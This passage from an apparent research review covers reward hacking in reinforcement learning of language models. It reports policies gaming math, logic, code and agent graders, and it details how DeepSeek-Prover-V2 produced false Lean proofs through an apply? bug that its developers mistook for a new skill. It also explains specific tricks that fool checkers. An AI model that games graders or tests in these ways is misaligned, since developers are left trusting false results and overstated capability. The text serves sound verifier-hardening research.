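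They then trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, an open model with seven billion parameters, for about 500 steps each, changing only which checker supplied the reward. In the run with the original checker, they also recorded the second checker's score as an oracle reward. The two scores moved together until around step 250. After that, the original checker's reward kept rising while the oracle reward levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a scale with a maximum of 10. In the run with the second checker, the gap stayed near zero.

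Because the two runs differed only in the checker, the comparison is strong evidence that the gap in the first checker caused the exploit. It also shows that a better checker can prevent an exploit from appearing. Helff and colleagues used the second checker from the start of a parallel run, so the comparison doesn't show that a patch can end an exploit already under way.

Helff and colleagues measured the gap between the two checkers' scores, so a gap of zero also doesn't rule out exploits that fool both. For example, a model could describe each eastbound train by all its properties and join the descriptions with "or". This would still be a list of examples, but it would pass both checkers as long as no westbound train fitted any of the descriptions, because renaming doesn't change the properties. Helff and colleagues don't report a policy doing this, but their measure could not have detected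 it.

Helff and colleagues also tested finished models on 1,000 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano gave 368 answers that passed the first checker and failed the second. Some answers from the larger GPT-5 disguised the list as a rule, saying that a train goes east if it has one of several named cars. Olmo-3 32B gave no such answers, while Olmo-3.1 32B, which had the same setup but longer reinforcement learning, gave 13. That fits the idea that some exploits appear only with more training, though 13 cases from one pair of models is weak support. The researchers could only presume how OpenAI had trained its models, so the GPT-5-nano result is weaker evidence about cause than their own training runs.

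The closest counterpart in math is an inequality copied from the question, which Math-Verify rejects when the reference is an interval. In both cases, the response restates part of the task in a form that the checker might accept as a solution. This is possible much more often in logic tasks, because every train puzzle supplies the labels a policy needs for the exploit, while few math questions contain an expression that could be mistaken for the answer.

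### Boxes added to please Math-Verify

Gupta and Joshi cite work in which policies learned to append \boxed{} to pass Math-Verify, a rule-based math checker. They present this as a way around false negatives, since the checker had been missing correct answers and the box made them easier to find.

If the answer in the box is correct, the policy isn't exploiting the checker, because it should have been getting reward for that answer anyway. Gupta and Joshi mention similar behavior in an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, who planted an error that made the checker reject answers in English, after which the policy switched to Chinese.

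An oracle reward, which measures whether answers are actually correct, could show whether a policy has learned a format the checker can parse or a way to make wrong answers pass. Suppose 60% of the policy's answers are correct but the checker accepts only 50% of its responses, because it can't parse some of the correct ones. If the policy only learns to put its answers in boxes, the checker's reward should rise towards 60% and stop there. The checker's reward can rise above 60%, while the oracle reward stays at 60%, if the boxes contain something that makes wrong answers pass.

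Another result that Gupta and Joshi cite fits the harmless explanation. The judge xVerify classified answers far more accurately than Math-Verify, but using it as the reward improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. The gain may have been small because a policy trained with Math-Verify learns to write answers that Math-Verify can read, so many of the checker's initial mistakes disappear during training. This is a guess, since the two graders differ in other ways.

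The habit of always putting answers in a box could still affect later exploits. It sends nearly all of a policy's answers through one part of the extraction code. The policy is then less likely to find gaps in the other parts, but it will test the rules for boxes millions of times.

### Credit for a number anywhere in the response

A small informal experiment trained a policy against an extraction rule with an obvious gap. The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, and the training data were 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The experiment compared three rules for deciding whether a response was correct:

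- A lenient rule accepted the response if the reference number appeared anywhere in it.
- A last-number rule looked only at the final number.
- A strict rule looked only inside answer tags that the prompt had asked for.

The lenient rule accepted 192 of 500 responses from the untrained model, and 57 of those were wrong according to another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The last-number rule accepted five wrong responses and the strict rule accepted two, but the strict rule also rejected 96 of the 140 correct responses because they lacked the tags.

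The last-number rule had the highest F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of correct answers accepted. It scored 0.938, compared with 0.813 for the lenient rule and 0.473 for the strict one. But it produced the worst model when each rule supplied the reward for 100 steps. Claude Haiku graded that model's accuracy on test problems at 0.320, compared with 0.460 for the lenient rule and 0.480 for the strict one. The untrained model also scored 0.460.

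These scores come from 50 test problems and one random seed, so 0.320 means 16 correct answers and 0.460 means 23, a difference that could easily be chance. The test used the most probable token at every step. When the model instead sampled its tokens, as it does in training, and the last-number rule was used for scoring, the ranking changed, with the last-number policy scoring 0.325 and the strict one 0.282. Reading the responses turned up ordinary arithmetic errors and no trick that would explain the low score.

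The lenient run is more relevant to exploits because the policy could have raised its reward by filling its working with numbers so that one might match. During training, its reward under the lenient rule rose from 0.377 to 0.498, while its accuracy under the last-number rule rose from 0.258 to 0.335, so the gap grew from about 12 to 16 percentage points. That might be the start of an exploit or just noise, since the gap had been 13 points at step 80. A run of 100 steps is too short to tell, and far shorter than the runs in which late exploits appeared against judges and the logic checker.

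In a separate run, the reward depended only on the tags. The share of correctly formatted responses reached 0.967 within 20 steps and later 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. The reward never checked the answer, so this wasn't an exploit of a gap in a checker either. It shows how quickly even a very small model can learn a rewarded format.

### The cases and their evidence

The table leaves out an exploit of the proof checker Lean and errors that researchers planted. A dash marks a detail that doesn't apply or wasn't reported.

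| Grader and source | Onset | What the policy wrote | Fix and result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone (*From Accuracy to Robustness*) | No exploit reported, including in a 700-step run | – | – | Measured, but a small exploit could have escaped notice |
| Fine-tuned judge behind Math-Verify (*From Accuracy to Robustness*) | About step 450; step 400 and about step 200 on other data | "{" or gibberish | Different judge in a new run; gap of at most 0.004 | Measured |
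| Yes-or-no judge on MATH (cited by Gupta and Joshi) | Within about 170 steps | Mostly nothing | Judge fine-tuned; no collapses, but a new search found more gaps | Measured, second-hand |
| Judge that favoured reasoning phrases (cited by Gupta and Joshi) | – | "Thought Process:" | – | Measured, second-hand |
| Logic checker (Helff and colleagues) | About step 250 | Lists of named trains | Checker with renamed objects in a parallel run; gap near zero | Measured |
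| Judge for agent tasks (*Gaia2*) | – | Complex code inside an action | Style check; no further hacking in follow-up experiments | Reported in passing |
| Tests for code patches (*Beam Model Technical Report*) | – | – | Separate environment and a judge for passing patches | Reported in passing |
| Math-Verify and added boxes (cited by Gupta and Joshi) | – | \boxed{} | – | Reported in passing, second-hand; probably not an exploit |
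| Lenient extraction on GSM8K | No clear exploit in 100 steps | – | – | Anecdotal |

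## An exploit of a formal proof checker

Guo and colleagues left proofs out of DeepSeek-R1's training because it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, largely removes that difficulty because users write a theorem and its proof as code and the software checks every step. But another DeepSeek model got a checker built on Lean to accept false proofs, and its developers mistook the exploit for a new mathematical skill.

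### What Lean checks

Most Lean proofs consist of tactics, commands that carry out steps such as simplifying an expression or applying a known theorem. Lean runs the tactics, assembles a complete proof in its underlying logic and passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks whether each step follows from the rules. If a tactic produces an invalid proof, the kernel should reject it. Users therefore have to trust the kernel, but not the much larger body of code around it.

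Formal proof checking is far stricter than answer matching, because the checker rejects a proof with a single wrong step even if the conclusion is true. But *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) explains that the checker's kernel certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given.

Lean also lets users write the placeholder `sorry` in place of a missing part of a proof. Lean then prints a warning instead of an error and processes the rest of the file. A program that rewards proofs must therefore check that the kernel accepted a complete proof, not just that Lean ran without an error.

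### Thirteen extra problems

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released in April 2025, comes in two sizes, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) report using GRPO for reinforcement learning, with 32 attempts at each of 256 problems per iteration. Each attempt received a reward of 1 if Lean verified the proof and 0 otherwise.

Ren and colleagues tested the 671B and 7B models on PutnamBench, a set of 658 problems from an undergraduate competition. The 671B model solved 49. The 7B model solved 23 in a mode that writes the proof without reasoning first, including 13 that the larger model had not solved, which raised the combined total to 62. Under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", they noted that the 7B model often used Cardinal.toNat, a function that turns a cardinal number (the size of a set) into an ordinary whole number,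 and that the 671B model's outputs did not contain it. They suggested that this technique helped the 7B model with problems about the sizes of finite sets.

The small model's score on PutnamBench was also odd because it solved more problems without reasoning (23) than with it (11). Reasoning had improved its results on two other benchmarks. On miniF2F, a set of mostly high-school competition problems, it solved 82.0% of the test problems with reasoning and 75.0% without. On ProofNet, which draws on undergraduate textbooks, it solved 29.6% with reasoning and 24.7% without. If all 13 extra proofs on PutnamBench were false, the score without reasoning would fall to 10, below the score with reasoning. This evidence is only circumstantial, but it would have been a good reason to recheck the proofs.

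### How a missing theorem passed

The false proofs combined a tactic called `apply?` with a type error. The tactic searches Lean's library for theorems that could prove the current goal and prints suggestions. If no suggestion proves the goal, the tactic fills the gap with a `sorry` so that a person can keep working.

The error involved universes, the levels into which Lean sorts its types to avoid paradoxes. Cardinal.toNat can leave one of these levels undetermined. In Lean 4.9.0, the version that DeepSeek used, the combination worked as follows:

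1. `apply?` finds no proof and inserts a `sorry` without logging an error.
2. Lean runs into the universe error and stops before it passes the theorem to the kernel.
3. The inserted `sorry` suppresses the message about the universe error, and Lean never reaches the point where it would print its usual warning.
4. The run ends with no error, but the theorem does not exist.

The proof never reached the kernel, so the kernel was not at fault. The program around Lean apparently counted the proof as correct because Lean reported no problem. Huajian Xin, a co-author of the paper, said that the previous model's checker had relied on Lean's warning messages and that the new one should work the same way.

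One of the two proofs printed in the paper's appendix is for a problem from the 2005 Putnam competition. An *n* × *n* grid contains only 1s and −1s, its rows are mutually orthogonal, and somewhere in it is an *a* × *b* block of 1s. The task is to show that *ab* ≤ *n*. The model's argument is essentially this chain:

$$ab = \text{toNat}(ab) \le \text{toNat}(n) = n.$$

The two equalities only convert the numbers to cardinals and back. The entire problem is to prove the inequality in the middle, and there the model wrote `apply?`. The model never used the fact that the rows are orthogonal.

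### Who found the bug, and how many proofs it affected

Readers found the problem within days, in a thread on the Lean community's chat site (Jiang, *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, 2025). On 1 May, Wang Jingting pointed out that both proofs in the appendix used `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing else of substance. Another participant ran the first proof through a different checker, which classed it as incomplete. Pietro Monticone then found a third case among DeepSeek's published miniF2F solutions.

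Thomas Zhu worked out the mechanism. He at first thought Cardinal.toNat was not involved, but changed his mind the next day after reproducing the fault in Lean 4.9.0. Another participant reduced the exploit to a few lines that "prove" that any whole number is less than or equal to any other. Zhu couldn't run the second PutnamBench proof as printed because its indentation was wrong. He thought it used the same bug, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues count it among at least three claimed proofs that did.

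The exploit had little effect on the miniF2F results. A participant in Jiang's thread checked the 439 proofs DeepSeek had published, and 438 passed. The false one belonged to the validation set, so it doesn't affect the paper's headline score of 88.9% on the test set.

The PutnamBench results are harder to assess because DeepSeek had not published those proofs. The two in the appendix illustrate the pattern that Ren and colleagues noticed in the 7B model's work, so they are probably among the 13. The status of the other 11 is unknown. Zhu strongly suspected that every proof in which the 7B model used Cardinal.toNat had the same fault, but he could not check. Elliot Glazer, the lead mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI, expressed similar doubts about the PutnamBench proofs (InfoQ, 2025).

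It is also unclear what DeepSeek corrected. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, asked the team to recheck every claimed proof and report any change in its scores. George Tsoukalas, who verifies results for the PutnamBench leaderboard, replied that DeepSeek had sent him its proofs and that checking them would take time. Neither that discussion nor the 2026 audit gives the outcome, and the paper reports the total of 62 without mentioning the bug.

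### When the pattern arose

Ren and colleagues do not report the training step at which the pattern appeared or how its frequency changed. Even the stage of training is uncertain. The 7B model's non-reasoning mode learned partly from expert iteration, in which a model attempts unsolved problems and the proofs that Lean verifies become new training examples. The model also went through reinforcement learning, and either method would reinforce a false proof that the checker accepted.

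In the miniF2F case, the exploit may have appeared during expert iteration, before reinforcement learning began. According to the paper, 220 of the validation problems were solved during the expert-iteration curriculum, and the finished 671B model later solved two more, both from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The problem with the false proof is a general inequality and not from that examination, so DeepSeek must have counted it among the 220. But DeepSeek may have replaced the proof that originally earned the credit with a later one, so the exploit could have appeared later.

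Rute asked why, if `apply?` could solve anything, the model didn't use it everywhere. This is a good objection to the idea that the model had learned to exploit the bug. Part of the answer is that `apply?` works only in combination with the universe error, without which Lean prints its usual warning. Still, the full trick works on any statement, true or false, so a policy that had mastered it could have "solved" nearly all of PutnamBench. The 7B model solved 23 problems with 1,024 attempts at each, so it had at most learned to use the trick occasionally.

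Xin said that he had not seen `apply?` in any proof by the previous model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which used the same testing environment. The earlier model therefore probably could have exploited the gap but didn't. If so, the exploit is late in the sense that it appeared in a later model, though the evidence is one developer's recollection.

### Closing the gap around the kernel

Accounts differ on when Lean's developers fixed the bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give version 4.20.0, while tests in Jiang's thread showed the silent failure only in versions up to 4.12.0. Either way, DeepSeek was using an affected version, and an upgrade would have restored the warning. But upgrading can also break proofs written for older versions. When a participant reran DeepSeek's miniF2F proofs in version 4.19.0, 73 failed, mostly because theorems in the library had been renamed. A policy trained on the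 old library would get no reward for such proofs until it learned the new names.

Several other checks were available, and they would have had quite different effects:

| Check | What it does | Effect on the false proofs |
|---|---|---|
| `lake build` | Compiles the file and reports errors | None, because Lean printed no error |
| `#print axioms` | Lists the axioms on which a theorem depends, including any `sorry` | Reports that the theorem does not exist |
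| lean4checker | Runs compiled theorems through the kernel again | None by itself, because there was no theorem to recheck |
| Rob Lewis's autograder | Compares a submission with a reference file | Reports that the theorem is missing |

Rute calls lean4checker the gold standard in general, but it would have missed this fault, which the much simpler command `#print axioms` exposes. That command isn't fully reliable either, because Zhu found a separate bug in Lean 4.19.0 that made it report no axioms for a false statement whose "proof" contained `sorry`. Lean still printed an error when it compiled the file, so a developer would have needed to check both the compiler errors and the axioms. There is no sign that DeepSeek's model exploited this second bug.

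The Lean community has since released comparator, a tool that allows only a conservative set of axioms and forbids tactics such as `native_decide`. That tactic proves a claim by running compiled code, so the result depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and compiler bugs have produced proofs of false statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend patched versions of Lean, axiom checks and the strictest possible verification inside the reward. They also warn that comparator doesn't solve every problem, citing the `apply?` bug. They don't report trying comparator on the three proofs. By Rute's account, any tool that requires the named theorem to exist should reject them.

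New bugs have continued to turn up. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) presented a bogus proof that Lean displayed as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1 and is patched in 4.34.0-rc1. The security firm's finding is not evidence that a policy has exploited the bug.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

None of these checks can detect whether a formal statement means the same as the original problem. A problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, concerned an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is *N*. The formal version required that no number smaller than *N* be a period, but its writers forgot to exclude 0. Every word trivially has period 0, so no word met the conditions. Anything follows from contradictory conditions, so a prover could give a valid proof without doing any combinatorics.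 The developers have since corrected the statement.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched five benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems, for faults like this. Their programs raised 4,833 warnings and in 398 cases proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample. Both counts include repeated errors because several variants contain the same problems.

Some of these faults hinder the prover by making a statement impossible to prove. After the team corrected 20 such statements, DeepSeek's 7B model solved three of them and another prover solved two. Other faults make a statement too weak, and therefore easier to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Harmonic's system Aristotle found a trivial proof of a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős because the formal version was weaker than he had intended, which nobody had noticed before.

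Language models can help find these mismatches but raise many false alarms. On 92 selected problems, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the labelled errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so a person would still have to review each warning.

### What carries over to answer checkers

An unfaithful statement corresponds to a wrong reference answer. The `apply?` bug is closer to gaps in extraction and parsing, such as the one in NVIDIA's checker that accepts "not $7$" as 7. In both cases, the mistake happens before the final check, so a stricter final check would not fix it.

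A similar exploit could take longer to confirm in an answer checker than in Lean. Once readers suspected DeepSeek's proofs, they could find out whether Lean's kernel had accepted them. An answer checker has no stricter core to check against, so researchers need a person, a judge or a second set of rules to confirm a suspected false positive, and each of those can also make mistakes.

Reading a model's outputs may not be enough to expose an exploit. Ren and colleagues examined the 7B model's proofs, spotted the unusual function, noticed that the larger model didn't use it and printed two examples, but they interpreted the pattern as a mathematical technique. No one identified the bug until outside readers asked what the printed proofs actually proved and ran them through other checks.

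## The case that patching converges

A policy trained against a patched version of Lean can no longer use the `apply?` bug. The optimistic view is that answer checkers can be made safe the same way, one fix at a time. A checker is a short program with a limited number of rules. Each fix closes a gap permanently, and false positives are already rare on ordinary output, so after enough fixes a policy should have nothing left to exploit.

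### Why the gaps could run out

A checker's code is finite, but it can accept infinitely many wrong answers. For example, a relative tolerance of one part in ten thousand accepts 10,001 for 10,000 and 50,003 for 50,000. Deleting the one line of code that applies this tolerance closes the gap for every reference answer at once. A developer therefore has to work through the list of rules, which is much shorter than the list of wrong answers.

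A fix can also open a new gap, depending on how the developer writes it. Let $A$ be the set of responses that the old checker accepts for some reference, and $T$ the set that passes a new test. If the checker now requires both, it accepts

$$A \cap T \subseteq A.$$

If a checker accepts the set of answers $A$, a patch can add a second test that accepts the set $T$. When an answer must pass both tests, the patched checker accepts $A \cap T$. This adds no false positives, because the checker can't accept anything it used to reject, though it may add false negatives. When passing either test is enough, the checker accepts $A \cup T$, and any wrong answer that only the new test accepts becomes a new false positive. Judges that recheck rejected answers are patches of this second kind.

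Retraining a judge offers no such guarantee, because it can change any verdict. The fine-tuned judge that a policy exploited behind Math-Verify accepted gibberish less often than the original judge but accepted lone symbols more often.

A developer can also close most of the gaps at once. Suppose every reference is a whole number from 0 to 999, and the checker accepts a response only if its last box contains exactly the reference's digits. The strict mode in NVIDIA's NeMo RL checks answers this way. The checker still accepts "not \boxed{7}" when the reference is 7, but a policy gains nothing by writing that. Patching converges after one fix for such a dataset. It is much less clear how far this extends to fractions, intervals and equations, which have many correct forms.

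Math answers also give a policy little else to attack. Gupta and Joshi describe training in which the policy could modify the checker itself. Its early attempts failed and stopped for a while, but later ones succeeded, most readily when honest reward was scarce. A policy that answers math problems only writes text, so it cannot modify the checker as long as the parser never runs that text as code.

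### Who supports the view

Several researchers support parts of this argument without claiming that a finite number of fixes ends exploitation. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) comes close to that claim. It argues that hardening a grader can address exploits by agents with ordinary access, though no patch can stop developers from leaking the answers to their own agents. The paper studies benchmarks for AI agents, where graders are far more complicated than a comparison of two numbers.

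*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) begins with a stronger claim: "In mathematics and code the verifier is exact." If that were true, patching would be unnecessary. The sentence is background to experiments on other tasks, in which the researchers deliberately degraded a grader and policies exploited it, so it is better evidence of a common assumption than of how good math checkers are.

Others suggest the remaining gaps may not matter much. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts of what reinforcement learning does with false positives. In the first, training amplifies them. In the second, they are mostly harmless, and the wrong answers a trained policy is rewarded for are ones the model already produced before training. The evidence for the second account includes the MBPP programming study described earlier, where training with leaky tests instead of hardened ones changed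 held-out accuracy by only 0.20 points.

That result makes patching less urgent, but it isn't evidence that patching converges. A stronger model could still exploit a gap that did no harm over 800 steps with one model.

### False positives on ordinary output

The claim that false positives are rare rests on tests like the one in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, where rule-based checking produced no false positives on 500 MATH problems and a judge produced 168.

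Only a wrong response can be a false positive, though, so 500 is too large a denominator. The model in that test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solves about 52% of these problems, which leaves roughly 240 wrong responses. A checker that accepts up to about 1.2% of wrong answers could still produce zero false positives in 240.

Cai and colleagues also trained four models with each grader. In a third set of runs, a small judge rechecked a random tenth of the answers that the rules had rejected. The scores are averages over six math benchmarks:

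| Model | Before training | Rules | Judge | Rules with rechecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 |

The rules did better than the judge for every model, and the judge left the Llama model worse than before training. Even the rechecks, meant to recover correct answers, slightly lowered the score in three of four cases.

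This fits the idea that training against strict graders works better. But Cai and colleagues don't report what the policies trained with the judge learned to write, so exploitation may not be the reason for those policies' lower scores. The judge also rejected more correct answers than the rules did (81 versus 52), which could explain some of the difference.

The runs were also too short to provide much evidence about late exploits. For the smallest Qwen model, the reported number of rechecks implies fewer than 100,000 rollouts, while the policy that exploited the judge behind Math-Verify needed about 3.7 million.

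### Ray's hardened checker

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* gives the most direct demonstration of successive fixes. Its author, Jaideep Ray, wrote a deliberately bad math checker, a strict one, and several intermediate versions. A program then generated responses to simple arithmetic problems. Some were correct answers in unusual forms, such as equivalent fractions. Others were wrong answers that a weak checker might accept, such as a response that mentions the right number before giving a different final answer.

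Each round of the test had 200 responses, 120 of them wrong. The fixes are cumulative:

| Checker | Wrong answers accepted, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Accepts the first number it finds | 100 |
| Requires a marked final answer | 28 |
| Also rejects contradictory final answers | 28 |
| Also requires a close numerical match | 0 |

One fix removed 72 of the 100 false positives, and the contradiction check removed none. It might have removed some if Ray had added it first, or if the program had generated other kinds of contradiction. In a similar test of tool calls (structured requests that a model sends to other software), each fix reduced the number of wrong responses accepted, from 437 out of 500 to 374, 187, 124, 62 and finally 0.

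The gaps in the bad checker were also easy to find. Ray ran 100 searches through a fixed pool of response templates, guided only by the checker's verdicts. Of these, 94 found an exploit within two queries, and all 100 did within four. If the worst gaps are this easy to find, a developer can find them with little effort before training starts.

Ray then tried Math-Verify on 100 of the generated responses, 60 of which counted as wrong. Math-Verify accepted all 40 correct responses and 10 of the wrong ones. All 10 gave the reference value in a sentence but counted as wrong because they lacked the final-answer marker that Ray's format requires. A person might well have accepted some of them, so the result is closer to a disagreement about format than to ten bugs in Math-Verify.

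The zero at the bottom of the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ray designed the wrong responses around the same list of bugs that the fixes addressed. A checker with all the fixes should reject those responses. Neither the responses nor the fixes would have covered an unforeseen bug.

Ray added an adaptive search, but aimed it at the bad checker. The search kept responses that the bad checker accepted and the strict one rejected, then altered them further. After one round, the share of such responses among the math cases rose from 51% to 100%. The search would have discarded any response that wrongly passed both checkers, so it could not find a gap in the strict one.

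Ray didn't train a language model either, but used two simple optimisers that choose among fixed templates. When the bad checker supplied the reward, one of them reached a reward of 0.97 with only 17% of its responses correct. With the strict checker, the average reward and the share of correct responses were both 0.906, but they had to match because Ray also used the strict checker to measure correctness. Ray notes that a false-positive rate of zero applies only to the generated cases. The study is good evidence that a developer can close a known gap without reopening an earlier one, but it doesn't test whether any unknown gaps remain.

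### A patched grader in training

Unlike Ray's study, *Gaia2* includes a policy that trained against a grader after the grader's developers had patched it. The grader uses exact rules for some parts of an agent's action, such as which email it replies to, and a judge for free text. The policy exploited the judge's handling of free text. In the example the developers give, the agent was supposed to tell the user which contact appears in the most calendar events. It instead sent a long, convoluted piece of template code for counting events, which named no contact, and the judge accepted it.

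In their follow-up experiments, the developers stopped the exploit with a style check that applies to every task, rather than by blocking template code specifically. If patching converges, it should work this way, with one general fix closing a whole class of exploits. But this is only one example, and the exploit was in a judge rather than a rule-based checker.

The developers also tested the grader on 450 hand-labelled agent runs. Of the runs it accepted, 99% were correct, compared with 53% of those accepted by a judge that assessed each run as a whole. As in the test by Cai and colleagues, the runs came from models that had not trained against the grader. The developers also altered correct actions, some in ways that should change the verdict and some in ways that should not, but they warn that such tests "only catch anticipated behaviors".

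### Repairs to coding tasks

Coding tasks provide much more evidence about repairs, but it is less encouraging. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, studied bug-fixing tasks in which a model succeeds if its patch passes a set of tests. Rajan calls a task hackable if a patch can pass its tests while behaving differently from the reference fix.

The first version of the audit, from June 2026, reported that adding tests had repaired 9 of 11 hackable tasks. Language models had both written the tests and judged that they worked. Rajan later ran everything and withdrew the claim. Three of the 11 tasks had never been hackable, because the only patches that passed were in fact the reference fix. The model judge had rated seven of the other eight as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. No other version of the procedure repaired more than two.

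Of the 105 new tests that clearly passed or failed on the reference fix, 65 (61.9%) failed, meaning they rejected a correct solution. Some had a wrong import path, and one asserted the opposite of the function's documented behavior. If a team had trained on these tasks with the "hardened" tests, correct work would have been penalized.

Rajan got much better results by keeping a test only if the reference fix passed it and the wrong patch failed it. In public data used to train a coding model, the audit found 324 wrong patches that the original tests had accepted. Rajan produced a working test for 290 of them. Each test is known to block only the patch it was written for, so the tasks may still accept other wrong patches.

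Developers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, a coding benchmark. Rajan then tested a sample of 100 tasks and still found exploits in 23. In one, the supposed query rewriter was a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Rajan also found a working test for each of the 23 tasks.

The number of gaps found also depends on which model searches for them. On 49 tasks from another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits in 22.4%, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 57.8%. A developer who had tested only with the older model would have missed most of them. This counts against the claim that patching converges, which requires that stronger policies find nothing new.

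A weaker model can help defend against a stronger one. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) tests repeated rounds of attack and repair by a fixed, weaker model. According to Rajan, the repairs cut the success rate of Claude Opus 5's attacks on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, from 69.9% to 12.1%, so about one attack in eight still worked.

Coding tasks probably make patching look harder than it is for math answers. No finite set of tests can rule out every wrong program, since a program can return the right results for the tested inputs and nonsense for all the others, as the table of 16 queries did. A math response ends in a single answer, which a checker can examine in full.

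Scientific tasks are a closer comparison, because their graders check results such as fitted parameters. Rajan instructed an AI agent to cheat on Terminal-Bench-Science, with an hour for each task, and it failed on all 61 tasks it finished. Rajan also corrupted the correct outputs for 40 tasks in 780 ways, for example by scaling or shuffling the values. Five of the 40 graders accepted an output that was clearly wrong. One accepted a map whose values all differed from the reference by a factor of 1.34, and another accepted an output that was missing the locations it was supposed to check.

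The attacks had not exploited any of these five, so an attacker's failure is poor evidence that a grader has no gaps. However, a policy may rarely reach a gap that a capable attacker can't find in an hour.

### What strictness costs

The main objection to this argument is that a developer can always remove false positives by making the checker reject more answers, but it will then reject some correct ones. Ray also makes this point: "Stricter is not always better".

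Ray's own figures are weaker evidence than they seem that stricter checkers reject correct answers. Ray tried Math-Verify and a stricter checker built on SymPy on the same 100 responses. The stricter checker accepted none of the 60 wrong responses, but it could parse only 76% of all responses, compared with 90% for Math-Verify. However, both checkers accepted all 40 correct responses, so every response that the stricter one failed to parse was wrong.

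In real output, Cai and colleagues counted 52 correct answers that the rules rejected, which was more than a tenth of all responses and a larger share of the correct ones. Xin's audit and *TinyV* also found that rules reject many correct answers because of how a model writes them.

A strict answer format can reduce false negatives, because a policy can learn the format, as some did when they added boxes for Math-Verify. Training corrects false negatives of this kind but makes exploitable false positives more common. This is a good reason to prefer a checker that is too strict over one that is too lenient.

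The policy has to stumble on the format before it can learn it, though. Suppose that an untrained model solves 60% of the problems but uses the required format only 5% of the time, whether or not it is right. The checker then accepts 3% of its responses. In a group of eight rollouts, the chance that it accepts at least one is

$$1 - 0.97^8 \approx 0.22.$$

The policy learns nothing from the other 78% of groups, because every rollout in a group gets the same reward. If the model used the format 95% of the time, nearly 99% of groups would contain both accepted and rejected rollouts. A clear instruction in the prompt, or some examples of the format before reinforcement learning begins, could therefore prevent a lot of wasted training.

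A checker that rejects correct answers because of their format can make a model worse, as well as slow its training. Cai and colleagues deliberately made a checker reject 5% of correct answers in standard formats and 45% in others, and accept 20% of wrong answers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score fell from 20.3 before training to 17.6 after it. A good checker would probably have much lower error rates, and accepting wrong answers may have caused some of the decline.

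The same researchers propose a way to live with false negatives without loosening the rules. It changes how much each verdict counts in the update. If $\rho^-$ is the share of correct responses that the checker rejects, an accepted response gets a weight of $\rho^-$ and a rejected one gets $\rho^- - 1$. When the checker rejects 20% of correct responses, the weights are +0.2 and −0.8, and the average weight of a correct response is

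$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times (-0.8) = 0.$$

A wrong response that the checker always rejects has a weight of −0.8. Training then works by making wrong responses less likely and, on average, doesn't penalize correct ones for the checker's mistakes. The rechecks supplied the estimate of $\rho^-$, and together with them this method beat the rules alone by 1.4 to 2.4 points on all four models.

The correction doesn't stop the checker from accepting wrong answers. A wrong answer that fools the checker gets +0.2 while other wrong answers get −0.8, so a policy still gains by learning what fools it. The calculation also assumes that rejections are random, whereas a real checker rejects particular formats. In Cai and colleagues' runs, the judge could overturn some rejections as well as estimate how common they were, which would add the judge's own false positives.

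Some answers don't fit a strict format. A developer can ask for fractions in lowest terms, but 1/√2 and √2/2 are both reasonable forms of the same number, and multiplying the equation of a plane by any nonzero constant gives another correct equation. The developer could specify one form in the prompt, but the checker might then reject correct answers written in another. A parser that recognises every form would avoid this, but it would bring back the rules in which most of the known gaps occur. Dropping such questions keeps the checker simple, but the policy then trains on a narrower range of mathematics.

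## The case that patching only delays exploitation

A developer can patch only the gaps that someone has found. Training runs millions of responses through the checker and reinforces whatever it accepts, including answers that nobody thought to test. On the pessimistic view, closing one gap leaves the policy to find the next, and a stronger policy will write responses that earlier tests never contained. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) claims more generally that more capable agents get better at discovering subtle flaws in their rewards.

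Xin's audit produced 307,420 verdicts from edits chosen in advance. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run had about 5.3 million rollouts, roughly 17 times as many, and the responses changed as the policy learned.

Suppose a checker has three gaps, and a policy triggers them by chance in one rollout per thousand, one per 100,000 and one per ten million. At 512 rollouts per step, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run, the policy would trigger the first gap after about 2 steps on average, the second after about 195 and the third after about 19,500. Closing the first two gaps leaves the third open, but that run ended after 10,400 steps, so the policy would have had only a 41% chance of triggering it even once. Patching could therefore delay exploitation past the end of training, unless something makes the third gap more likely to be triggered, such as a longer run or a policy that produces the rare trigger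 more often.

### Skalse and colleagues' theorem

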